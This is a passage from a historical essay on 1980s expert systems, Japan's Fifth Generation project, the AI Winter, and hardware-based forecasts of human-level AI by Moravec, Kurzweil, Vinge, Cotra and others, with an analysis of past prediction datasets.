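A textbook quoted by Muehlhauser says that R1 was saving DEC about $40 million a year by 1986, while Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon* gives $25 million. Neither explains the calculation. A large saving is plausible because customers paid only once their machines worked, so a missing part could delay payment.

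### Upkeep, and cases the rules did not cover

DEC renamed the program XCON and kept adding rules. It had about 2,500 by 1984 and 6,200 by 1987. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reported that about half of the rules changed every year, or roughly 60 a week. New products needed new rules, and changing one rule could upset others, because each rule's action affects which rules match next. XCON still performed well, but it was becoming harder to change, and DEC was rewriting it in a new language.

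Polit, writing from inside DEC in *R1 And Beyond*, says that upkeep is probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC's engineers needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain R1 themselves. Bobrow and colleagues put the total effort at more than 50 person-years and report that DEC almost canceled the project three times. The word "expert" had led people to expect very good performance from the start, but the prototype kept making mistakes.

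DEC could justify the expense because XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986. Most expert systems were less valuable. According to the textbook Muehlhauser quotes, the chemical company DuPont had 100 in use and was saving about $10 million a year, an average of $100,000 per system.

Expert systems also failed on cases their designers had not foreseen. Bobrow and colleagues use the example of Mycin, a medical program whose rules connected symptoms with diseases. It had no model of how a disease causes symptoms or how a treatment cures it, so it could not work out an unfamiliar case from first principles. The rules in such programs usually did not specify which cases they covered. A doctor can often recognize a case beyond their knowledge and ask a colleague, but a program like this might apply the nearest rule and give a wrong answer without warning.

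### What Japan promised in 1981

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced a national project to develop a fifth generation of computers at a conference in October 1981, as *Introduction to the fifth generation* describes. The work began in 1982 at a new institute, ICOT, under Kazuhiro Fuchi, and was to take ten years.

The project relied on logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the computer looks for a proof. Given that Ann is Ben's parent, that Ben is Carl's parent, and that a parent's parent is a grandparent, it can work out that Ann is Carl's grandparent. Each use of a fact or rule counts as one logical inference. The plan called for a machine with about a thousand processors working at once, which would make between 100 million and 1 billion inferences a second, at least a thousand times faster than existing systems.

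The other goals were much vaguer. In *Report*, Shapiro (1992) quotes his summary from ten years earlier, according to which the project would produce complete systems for "the major computer applications of the next decade" and show that Japan did not just exploit other countries' research. Plans also mentioned common-sense knowledge and reasoning.

John McCarthy visited ICOT and judged these goals separately in a draft *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983). He had little doubt that the parallel machines would work, since building them was ordinary engineering. Common sense, however, required scientific discoveries "that cannot be scheduled in advance", and when he asked who at ICOT was working on it, the answer was "no-one".

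The book he was reviewing, by the expert-systems pioneer Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck, made more confident claims. Feigenbaum and McCorduck predicted that knowledge engineering, the craft of building expert systems, would dominate computing by the 1990s, and that the United States would be in deep trouble without an organized effort to compete.

### What ICOT had built by 1992

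ICOT finished its prototype, which came in five models. The largest had 512 processors and, according to ICOT's own page *What is PIM?*, ran at about 250 million reductions a second. A reduction is roughly one inference, so the machine reached the lower part of the target range.

The page's figure of 250 million inferences a second is the speed of one processor multiplied by 512, which assumes that all the processors are always busy. The test program joined lists together, which is one of the simplest things a logic program can do. Even a machine that reached that speed would not have overcome the combinatorial explosion, which, as Lighthill had noted, quickly cancels out gains in speed.

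The project did not achieve its wider goals. ICOT demonstrated its own programming language and operating system, along with experimental programs for diagnosing faults and designing circuits, but mainstream computing did not adopt logic programming. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the cost at ¥54.15 billion, about $417 million. In June 1992 *The New York Times* (reproduced by San José State University) described the effort as "fizzling to a close" and quoted Fuchi saying that critics now attacked the project "because we have failed to achieve such grand goals".

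ICOT's leaders were more positive in print. In *Preface*, Uchida and Fuchi wrote that they had solved most of the technical problems, and introduced favorable assessments from a workshop held that summer. But the foreign speakers they had asked for evaluations had worked with the project. Shapiro, one of the speakers, described the workshop as "psychological warfare" by logic programmers who wanted the ministry to extend ICOT's life.

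*The Evaluation of Parallel Inference Machines* (Kumon and Hatazawa, 1994) reports that by 1994 ICOT had adapted its language to run on ordinary workstations. Even ICOT's own software no longer needed its special hardware. Two of ICOT's machines are now in Tokyo's National Science Museum.

McCarthy was right about both the machines and common sense. Feigenbaum and McCorduck were wrong about the 1990s, when personal computers and the internet dominated computing and American companies led in both.

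### Strategic Computing and Cyc

In 1983 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, announced its own ten-year program, Strategic Computing. The agency promised a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage battles. By 1987 the vehicle could follow a road at a test site in Colorado, but it was far from ready for battlefield use. DARPA stopped new spending on AI under the program in 1988, according to the encyclopedia article *AI winter*. In 2005, more than ten years after the program was supposed to have succeeded, five driverless vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course in a race DARPA organized.

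Douglas Lenat wanted to give expert systems knowledge beyond their own fields. Without it, he said, a medical program might diagnose measles in a rusty car. In 1984, at an industry consortium in Texas, he began Cyc, an attempt to write down the everyday knowledge that people take for granted. This was close to the universal encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel had called "utterly chimerical". In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. He also expected that by the mid-1990s it would have enough knowledge to learn most of the rest by reading.

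Both forecasts failed. By 2017 Cyc had taken more than 1,000 person-years of work and held more than 24 million facts and rules, but it still depended heavily on people to enter its knowledge.

### Was this a second wave of belief in human-level AI?

Muehlhauser concludes that the enthusiasm of the early 1980s was mainly about useful narrow programs. His best evidence is a collection of 65 published forecasts of human-level AI, only three of which date from between 1971 and 1992. Two were by Hans Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz, and all three were based on trends in computing power, not on the success of expert systems. Muehlhauser came across other forecasts that the collection had missed, but a wave of such predictions would probably have added more than three to it.

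McCarthy's statements in these years also suggest that researchers had become more careful. When he gave his range of "five to 500 years" in 1977, he told the reporter that human-level AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. In 1978 he gave the same range for domestic robots. The 1977 range is of little use as a forecast, since it excludes only dates before 1982 and after 2477. Its arithmetic midpoint is 2229, but its geometric midpoint is 2027. McCarthy gave such a wide range because he thought the field needed discoveries, and nobody can predict when those will come.

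Press coverage provides some evidence on the other side. In 1982 *Fortune* began an article by comparing "genuine intelligence" in a computer to the Industrial Revolution and asking whether researchers were on the threshold of a breakthrough. *Creative Computing* (1984) said that Japan intended to "mass-produce the intelligent machine". But Muehlhauser points out that most of the *Fortune* article was about the difficulty of making even simple programs work. The article warned against the first-step fallacy and said that computer thought would need several breakthroughs to rise above "the idiot level". Two years later the same writer called expert systems a craze and reported that Minsky considered their techniques 20 years old.

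Some buyers thought expert systems were far more capable than they were. Roger Schank, an AI researcher at Yale, recalled a real estate developer who wanted to build an industrial park for expert-system companies. The developer believed that these programs contained everything a person knew and behaved "just like a person". When Schank said that nobody knew how to do that yet, the developer replied that this was what expert systems were. By contrast, people who asked John McDermott about a system for their own work usually expected less of it than he did.

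Muehlhauser's conclusion therefore seems right for researchers and for most of the companies that funded the work. Some of the public expected human-level AI, but few people with any knowledge of the field predicted when it would arrive.

### The warning of 1984

Schank told his story at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, in a panel discussion published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). The moderator, Drew McDermott, also of Yale, described a worst case five years ahead in which Strategic Computing collapsed, the Fifth Generation came to nothing, every startup failed, and researchers hurriedly renamed their projects because nobody would fund AI. He said some people called this the "AI Winter", a term now used for any period in which funding for and interest in AI fall after AI fails to meet expectations. McDermott did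 not think even a milder version was very likely, but wanted researchers to prevent one by "disciplining ourselves and educating the public".

Schank was more worried. Large companies were setting up AI groups whose members, he said, had often only read a book on the subject. He thought that when these groups produced less than expected, the companies' presidents would complain to the Secretary of Defense. Ronald Ohlander of DARPA expected some companies to fail but government funding to continue. When an audience member reminded him that DARPA had abandoned speech recognition research in the 1970s, he put the chances of that happening again at "nil".

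John McDermott doubted that disappointment would lead to cuts. He thought customers who got something useful, though less than they had hoped for, would simply become better informed. Another member of the audience then asked for examples of successful expert systems other than R1 and said, "I don't see any." McDermott named several, but admitted that he did not know how much their owners used them or saved by using them.

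Much of the worst case came true on schedule. The market for Lisp machines, expensive computers built to run AI programs, collapsed in 1987, and DARPA's cut followed in 1988. Ohlander had been right about the companies but wrong about DARPA, his own agency. But the Fifth Generation project ran its full term, and some companies kept using expert systems. DEC had 40 in use in 1988.

### Why the bust still came

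Researchers had learned from the 1960s to avoid dates for human-level AI, to choose narrow problems and to rely on specialists' knowledge instead of general search. This kept them from repeating Simon's mistakes, but their narrower promises could still disappoint companies that saw a good demonstration and did not anticipate the years of rule-writing that would follow. Ordinary computers also improved so quickly that the special ones built by Lisp machine makers, and later by ICOT, were no longer worth their price.

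Much of the money also came from companies and governments that had not lived through AI's earlier failures. Muehlhauser quotes a history of AI in which older researchers warned their younger colleagues not to claim too much, but these researchers were not the ones deciding how much to spend. Fear of Japan made it seem dangerous to delay investment. McCarthy complained in 1983 of "apocalyptic language" suggesting that only one country's computer industry could survive.

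Even researchers who saw the danger had reasons to join in. Patrick Winston of MIT told *Fortune* in 1982 that when funding was scarce, the field had become locked into "ever-increasing exaggeration". By 1984 money was plentiful, and researchers were tempted to leave research and sell something. Schank told the panel that he "got scared and started a company at the same time".

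## Dates drawn from the growth of computing power, 1988–2022

In the 1980s, the few researchers who predicted when human-level AI would arrive mostly used the same method. They estimated how much computing the brain does, extended the trend in how much computing a given sum of money buys, and looked for the year when the trend would reach their estimate for the brain.

Suppose the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁴ operations a second, an affordable computer does 10⁹, and affordable computers double in speed every 18 months. The computer is 100,000 times too slow, a gap of just under 17 doublings, so it should catch up in about 25 years. If the brain does ten times as much, the date moves by only five years, so a bad estimate of the brain need not ruin the prediction as long as the doubling continues. The method is also sounder than Henry Adams's curve, whose result depended on his choice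 of unit.

### Moravec and the retina

The robotics researcher Hans Moravec began to focus on computing power after trying to make a robot see. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, recalls that in the 1970s his laboratory's computer took seconds to go through every point of a camera image, and hours to match the views from two eyes. John McCarthy, who had founded the laboratory, held that existing computers lacked only the right programs, but Moravec concluded that they were about a million times too slow.

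Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gives the best-known version of his calculation. He started with the retina because biologists understand it well and because robot vision programs do a similar job:

1. The retina looks for edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each of these detections, so matching the retina takes 100 × 10⁶ × 10 = 10⁹ instructions a second.
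3. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so matching the brain takes about 10⁹ × 10⁵ = 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

The last step is doubtful, and Moravec's *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* calls it "a risky extrapolation". In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he had estimated only 10¹³. His *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) explains that he had then scaled up by the number of neurons, and later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The choice of scaling method matters even more than that tenfold change suggests. The 1998 paper gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000, which would put the brain at 10¹².

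Moravec checked his figure of 10¹⁴ instructions a second against chess. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer would have needed about 16,000 instructions for each, so Deep Blue was equivalent to a computer running about 3 × 10¹² instructions a second, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure. Moravec thought Garry Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, so he took the closeness of their match as support for the figure. The check is weak because nobody had measured that fraction, and a third or a three-hundredth might have seemed just as plausible.

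Moravec's own dates became later as he went on:

| Written | Operations a second | When the hardware would be ready |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1974–1978 | 10¹² | In about ten years, with a project on the scale of Apollo |
| About 1980 | 10¹² | About 2000, in a supercomputer |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | Before 2010 for $10 million, and by 2030 for $1,000 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | In the 2020s, for $1,000 |

Hans Moravec later remembered the cheaper machine in his 1988 prediction as costing $10,000. The early dates assumed that somebody would spend billions of dollars on one thinking machine, and nobody did. In 1998 he predicted that the computers would be ready in the 2020s, but he expected humanlike competence in about forty years, or around 2038. Robots would first pass through stages comparable to a lizard, a mouse and a monkey, each lasting a decade.

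Moravec also used hardware to explain why AI had disappointed people for so long. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became about 100,000 times more powerful, but a typical AI program still ran at about a million instructions a second, because laboratories had used the gains to buy cheaper machines for more people. By his scale, AI researchers had spent thirty years trying to reproduce human abilities with the computing power of an insect's brain. This explanation works well for the slow progress in vision, but less well for the theorem provers and general problem solvers of the 1960s, since the combinatorial explosion would have defeated their methods on much faster computers too.

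### Waltz and Vinge

David Waltz used the same method with very different numbers in *The Prospects for Building Truly Intelligent Machines* (1988). He began with the Connection Machine, a computer with up to 65,536 processors, which was 20 million times slower than the brain by the mathematician Jack Schwartz's estimate. Five of them would cost $20 million, the price of the most expensive supercomputer, and would still be four million times too slow. If speeds rose a thousandfold every ten years, the target of the Strategic Computing program, $20 million would buy enough processing power to match the brain by 2012. Enough memory would take until about 2017, because its price was falling tenfold every five years.

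Waltz's estimate of the brain's computing power was more than 100,000 times Moravec's of the same year, even if each operation handles 32 bits. Yet they gave nearly the same date for a machine costing $10 million to $20 million, because Waltz assumed that computing power would grow much faster. Moravec's 1993 paper *The Universal Robot* put the long-run trend at a thousandfold every twenty years. Their agreement is therefore poor evidence that either was right.

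Waltz thought that understanding the mind and writing the software for a thinking machine would take until "well beyond 2017", and that the machine might then need twenty years to grow up, as people do.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted machines more intelligent than people, based "largely" on the steady improvement in hardware. He called their arrival the Singularity because he thought nobody could foresee what would follow once such machines, like I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine, began designing their successors. A colleague had pointed out that for thirty years AI enthusiasts had been promising results within the next thirty, so Vinge gave fixed dates, writing, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." In the abstract, he gave a narrower forecast that people would have the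 means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years". That deadline passed in 2023 without such a machine, but the wider range runs until 2030.

Vinge was unusually clear about what could prove him wrong. At a 1992 workshop, most participants expected hardware to match the brain in ten to forty years, but a minority thought a single neuron might do far more computing than people believed. If so, computers might be ten billion times too slow. Vinge wrote that hardware would then level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing it, and nothing would ever "wake up". Hardware did not level off. He also expected many false starts in developing the software, so he thought intelligent machines would arrive only after computers had become substantially more powerful than the brain.

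Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) compared several estimates of the brain's computing power with the trend in computer hardware and argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the 21st century.

### Kurzweil's 2029

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had worked on machines that read print and recognize speech, made this kind of forecast famous. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), he predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test between 2020 and 2070. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he settled on 2029 for human-level machines, and in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he added 2045 for the Singularity.

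AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs Kurzweil's argument for dating the Singularity to 2045. In the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations a second. If the world spent $10¹² a year on computers, a billion times as much, each year's new machines would do 10²⁶ calculations a second, Kurzweil's figure for all living human brains together. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy that much, so each year's new machines would have a billion times the capacity of all those brains. Kurzweil called this the Singularity, and did not date it to the early 2030s because he thought the events of those years would not yet change human intelligence profoundly enough.

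As AI Impacts points out, Kurzweil did not explain why the change should wait for a factor of a billion. He agreed that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient", and expected the software to come from studying the brain. He said that the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases were doubling every year, and concluded that researchers would understand the brain well enough by the late 2020s. But doubling the data does not necessarily double understanding, and he had no measure of how much understanding a program would require.

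Kurzweil presented the hardware trend as one case of a "law of accelerating returns". According to Fisher and Severini, he accepted that each technology eventually levels off, but held that a steeper one always takes over, and traced this pattern back to the beginning of the universe. Armstrong and colleagues tested the law by imagining slightly different histories. A second and worse Black Death, or an industrial revolution in ancient Greece, could have moved the dates by centuries, so the law fails as an account of all history. It is more plausible when limited to computing, because it is hard to imagine a technological society in the past fifty years whose computers did not keep improving.

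In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, $20,000 on his date, with the money to go to charity. Kapor bet that "By 2029 no computer" will have passed the Turing test (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*). Kurzweil (2002) sets out the rules in *A wager on the Turing test*, and they are much stricter than those of most imitation games. Three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. Its median rank for humanness must also equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

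Kapor argues in *Why I Think I Will Win* that people know much more about human experience than they can put into words. A machine that learns from books will therefore lack this knowledge, he argues, and the judges will notice. Language models, which learned mostly from text, have weakened this argument by passing for human in short conversations. The bet sets a harder test, two hours with judges who know what to look for, and Kurzweil has until the end of 2029 to win.

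### Scoring Kurzweil

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* also contained many shorter-range predictions, for 2009 and 2019. Armstrong and colleagues divided those for 2009 into 172 statements and gave them to nine volunteers in random order. Each volunteer judged at least ten, and one judged all 172. A statement counted as true if it had come true by 2011. Armstrong later repeated the exercise for 2019, asking volunteers to rate 105 statements on a five-point scale (instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*). Thirty-four people replied, and 24 of them rated every statement.

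| Verdict | For 2009 (531 ratings) | For 2019 (3,078 ratings) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Could not decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | 50% |

The volunteers found 42% of the predictions for 2009 at least weakly true, and 24% of those for 2019. Kurzweil scored himself much higher. He first counted 102 of 108 predictions as correct, and then 127 of 147, or 86%, in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010). *Futurist predictions* notes that others often repeat the 86% figure.

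Part of the gap exists because the lists of 108, 147 and 172 statements differ. The rest comes mostly from how charitably people read them. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil*, which reported the results for 2009, suggested that generous readers will find a vague prediction basically true and stricter readers will not. Kurzweil said that even his wrong predictions "were not all wrong". How charitably people read matters more for long predictions with several parts. One reviewer who required every part to be right put the success rate at 10% to 20%. The volunteers had no stake in the result, so their figures are more trustworthy than Kurzweil's, but neither set is exact.

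Armstrong and colleagues thought 42% impressive, because many of the predictions were specific and far from obvious in 1999. They concluded that people should trust Kurzweil's trends more than his opinion of his own record. His predictions for 2019 did worse. The volunteers who rated them unanimously rejected five outright, most of them about virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images. They gave their highest rating to the prediction that a human underclass would still exist. Two of the failed predictions, that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely, came true in many places a year late because of the pandemic, which had nothing to do with his reasoning.

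### Whether hardware brings the program with it

The obvious objection to all these dates, and the one McCarthy made, is that a fast computer does nothing without the right program.

Moravec replied that more computing power changes how people make programs. On computers that ran a million instructions a second, he wrote, the best vision programs were carefully crafted by hand. At a hundred million, a program had so many settings that a learning procedure could adjust them better than a programmer could. In the late 1980s, for example, programs that read print relied on hand-made descriptions of parts of letters. When computers became about ten times faster, new programs learned unusual typefaces from examples. Speech recognition followed the same course. Sphinx II, a 1992 system, learned from hundreds of hours of recordings of volunteers.

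This reply has held up very well. Waltz had described neural networks in 1988 that adjusted the strengths of their connections to fit examples, including one that learned to pronounce English from 4,500 sample words. The networks behind today's language models do the same on a much larger scale. They also needed new ideas, but many of those were ways of using more computing and data. Moravec also anticipated how companies would deliver trained networks. He expected large computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, to do the training "at the factory", so that every copy of the software would be "born" fully educated.

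In Hanson and Moravec (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether AI progress depended on the power of the typical researcher's computer. If so, he argued, funders could speed it up by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the others. Hanson meant this as a challenge to the theory that computing power drives AI progress, but in the 2020s a few companies did gain a large lead by concentrating computing power.

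### Cotra's report on the cost of training

Moravec and Kurzweil based their dates on the computing power needed to run a human-level program. If the program has to learn, it must also be trained, which can take far more computing. In September 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, published a draft report that rebuilt the method around the cost of training. She forecast the arrival of "transformative AI", meaning AI with an effect at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's.

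Cotra used the brain's computing power to estimate how large a neural network would have to be. She then estimated how many training examples it would need, using experiments on existing networks that had shown how this number should grow with size. The least certain quantity was the length of each example. A network that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately, but one that learns to run scientific projects might have to work for weeks before it gets any. Suppose a network uses 10¹⁵ operations a second and needs 10¹³ examples. Training takes 10²⁸ operations if each example lasts one second, and 3,600 times as many if each lasts an hour.

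Cotra compared these results with two extremes. A machine that learned as efficiently as a person would need only the computation a brain performs while growing up, about 10²⁴ operations (10¹⁵ a second for 10⁹ seconds, or roughly thirty years). If researchers had to repeat the whole evolution of nervous systems, they might need about 10⁴¹ operations. Cotra spread her probabilities between these extremes, then estimated when somebody could afford the training as chips became cheaper, algorithms improved and companies spent more. Her median date was about 2050.

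In 2022 Ajeya Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. The main reason was that she now thought AI would first have to automate only most AI research, which could then quickly lead to the automation of the rest of science. She also thought that learning to write code mostly requires short examples with quick feedback. AI had also improved faster on some tests than forecasters had expected.

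Under the new numbers, the chance is nearly 4% a year in the late 2030s but only 1% a year in the 2040s, which several readers found strange. Cotra replied that spending on AI was rising too quickly to continue for decades, so progress would slow if the boom did not produce transformative AI. Researchers had also just found that, for a fixed amount of computing, smaller networks trained on more data do better. Cotra counted this as a reason for a later date, although it made training more efficient. Her model fixed the size of the network by comparison with the brain, so needing more data for a network of that size meant needing more computing. A reader objected that a more efficient way to train good models should not push the date later. The objection seems right, unless AI does require a network as large as a brain.

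Cotra's report was more careful than the earlier forecasts, but its date still depended heavily on judgment. Another forecaster put different values into Cotra's spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030.

### How the dates look in 2026

The hardware forecasts did well, especially Moravec's. He reports that in 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and reached 10¹³ operations a second, several years before his deadline for a $10 million machine of that speed. He had forecast that the same speed would cost $1,000 by 2030, and a 2017 graphics card reached it for about $700. In 1998 he set a higher target of 10¹⁴ operations a second in the 2020s. In October 2022 Nvidia began selling a card for $1,599, or just under $900 in 1998 money, that does about 8 × 10¹³ operations a second, which is close enough to count.

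Kurzweil's hardware forecast for 2019 failed. He had expected a device costing about $6,000 in that year's money to do 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) found that an Apple desktop costing more than $10,000 managed about 1.1 × 10¹³, some 1,800 times too slow. Graphics cards gave better value, but $6,000 worth of them would still have been about 300 times too slow. Computing became cheaper quickly, but not as quickly as he had expected.

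Nobody has confirmed any of the estimates of the brain's computing power. Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations a second is still in use, but so are much higher figures, such as the 3 × 10¹⁶ that Mother Jones' *Human Power Computers Are Not Too Far Over the Horizon* (2018) called "roughly the consensus". Judging by language models, the power needed to run a capable program may be lower than any of these. LLaMA-3.1-405B, one of the models that passed for human, can write ten words or pieces of words a second on about 8 × 10¹² operations a second. That is slightly less than Moravec's figure of 1988, though the model cannot do everything a brain does. Training it took about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, which would have taken a computer with the power that Moravec gave the brain in 1998 about 12,000 years. Cotra was therefore right to shift attention to training.

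Some forecasters have since stopped using the brain to estimate how much computing AI will need. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) describes a model that forecasts when AI will be able to take over coding at a leading AI company. The model estimates the computing required from the length of the coding tasks AI can already complete. According to Sarma and colleagues, forecasts based on computing now center on the 2030s but still need independent testing.

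None of the main arrival dates has passed, including Kurzweil's 2029, Vinge's 2030, Moravec's 2038 or so, and both of Cotra's medians. That is one reason they look better than the founders' forecasts. Another is that AI can now prove theorems that specialists had failed to prove for decades, which makes Kurzweil's 2029 look far more reasonable than it did in 1999.

The dates also look close because limited computing power was one of the main constraints on AI. The forecasters were much less successful at predicting how AI would be developed. Kurzweil expected researchers to copy the brain, as IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* describes, but language models came from training on text. Waltz thought it very unlikely that a large network with random connections could learn the organization of a whole mind, yet language models start from random numbers. Moravec expected intelligence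 to grow out of robots that moved and saw, and hoped for multipurpose household robots by 2010. He ranked conversation with walking and handling objects among the last things machines would master, but it came before the other two. These mistakes had little effect on the dates because all the methods the forecasters had in mind needed roughly the same thing, a great deal of cheap computing.

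## What collections of past predictions show

Collecting as many predictions as possible and looking for patterns is a fairer test of AI forecasters than picking out examples, such as Simon's failed prediction about chess or Moravec's more accurate ones about hardware. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had made such a collection by 2012 for the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which only 95 were timeline predictions. The others included philosophical arguments that computers cannot think.

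Armstrong and Sotala analyzed these 95 predictions in their 2012 paper. They concluded that AI experts predict no differently from anyone else, and that people most often expect AI in 15 to 25 years. The conclusion about experts came from misreading a spreadsheet. The 15-to-25-year pattern is in the data, but it is weaker than their conclusion suggests.

### One date for each prediction

Very few of the 95 predictors gave a year by which they thought AI had a 50% chance of arriving. Sotala sorted the predictions into categories, and Armstrong explained in *AI timeline prediction data* how he had reduced each one to a single date. He took the midpoint of any range and the middle answer from each survey. He didn't adjust the dates of predictions about machines well above human level or somewhat below it, because the list had about as many of one as of the other. He also included his own 2007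 prediction that AI would arrive in 2207, though he no longer stood by it.

These rules leave out some skeptical views. Armstrong reported that before the 1990s nobody on the list had predicted that AI would take more than fifty years, but a reader recalled an old survey in which experts had. Michie's 1972 survey fits that description. Its largest group expected AI to take more than fifty years, but their answer is lost when only the middle answer is kept. People who thought AI impossible gave no date, so they don't appear on the graphs either.

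The median date on Armstrong's list was 2030. AI Impacts later edited the list and recorded the first year by which each prediction implied AI would more likely than not exist, which gave a median of 2037. Under Armstrong's rules, the edited list still gave 2030, so the seven-year difference came from how the predictions were interpreted.

### "15 to 25 years away"

Armstrong and Sotala counted the years between the date of each prediction and the date predicted for AI. The gap was 16 to 25 years in 21 of the 62 predictions they attributed to experts (34%) and in 13 of the other 33 (39%). This seemed to confirm the long-running joke that AI is always twenty years away.

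The predictions do peak in this ten-year period. Armstrong (2012), in *AI timeline predictions*, an earlier report of the results, noted that twelve predictions were for more than 75 years ahead. If the other 83 had been spread evenly over 75 years, about 11 would have fallen in any ten-year period, but 34 fell in this one. An even spread is a crude comparison, though, because people may have good reasons to think some decades more likely than others.

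But almost two-thirds of the predictions were outside the peak, and gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues reanalysed the data without the predicted dates after 2100 and still found a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 26 years. Armstrong and Sotala called the peak only "weak evidence" that experts prefer such dates. They were more worried that non-experts' predictions had the same peak, but their comparison of experts and non-experts turned out to be wrong.

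### Whether people predict AI in time to save themselves

Another popular theory was that people expect AI just before they would otherwise die. In the early 1990s Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her colleagues hoped to become immortal by copying their minds into computers. She collected public predictions of when this would be possible and compared each date with the year the predictor would turn seventy. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the years matched in every case. Maes presented the result in a 1993 talk but did not keep the data.

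Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, turned this into a general law in 2007, in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, published in The Technium. He called it the Maes-Garreau law, after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed a similar hope. It holds that most favorable predictions about future technology fall within the predictor's lifetime. Kelly had little evidence for it. He gathered predictions of the Singularity and found that about half of the predictors would live to see it if they all reached 100, which was a generous assumption.

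The database allowed a better test of Maes's version, in which people predict that the event will happen near the end of their own lives. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and in only 12 of them (22%) was the predicted date within five years of the predictor's expected year of death.

Kelly's claim, as worded, is only that most people expect AI before they die, whether one year before or forty. Sotala checked this too, assuming that everyone lives to 80 and counting only the earliest prediction from anyone who had made several. Of 46 people, 19 expected AI within their lifetime and 27 after it.

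AI Impacts tested the idea another way, by comparing people's ages with how long they expected to wait for AI. If people predicted that AI would arrive near the end of their own lives, a 30-year-old would expect it in about fifty years and a 60-year-old in about twenty. Age and predicted wait would then have a correlation close to −1. The actual correlation was −0.017, so the two were almost unrelated.

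All three tests count against the law for human-level AI. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* suggests that the law might still hold for copying minds into computers, since that could directly save the predictor from death and human-level AI would not. This is possible, but the main evidence for it is a chart that nobody kept.

### The column that did not record expertise

Katja Grace of AI Impacts discovered the mistake about experts while working with the spreadsheet. She explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that the public data did not classify people as experts and non-experts. A set of eight columns recorded how each predictor had reached a date, such as by a causal model, a philosophical argument or "expert authority". "Expert authority" seems to have meant that an expert had relied on intuition without giving further reasons, or that a non-expert had relied on experts.

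Armstrong and Sotala had apparently treated this column as a list of experts in their analysis. The column marked 62 predictions and left 33 unmarked, the same numbers they had attributed to experts and to everyone else. Sotala told Grace that this must have been what happened, and both he and Armstrong accepted the correction.

Because of the mistake, I. J. Good, Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks each counted as experts when they gave a date without reasons and as non-experts when they argued for one. Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher, counted as a non-expert, while Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the *Life* article about Shakey, counted as an expert.

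Armstrong and Sotala had therefore compared predicted dates that rested on authority with ones that mostly rested on something else, and found little difference. Grace was not surprised, since people like Kurzweil tend to give much the same date whether or not they explain it. But the result is almost no evidence about whether experts know more than other people. Armstrong and colleagues' 2014 article had meanwhile repeated the original finding, reporting a spread of 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts.

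Armstrong then repeated the count using AI Impacts' four groups of predictors. AGI researchers work specifically on human-level AI, while other AI researchers work on narrower problems. The last column gives medians for predictions made since 2000, from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Median date, since 2000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
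| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2031 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

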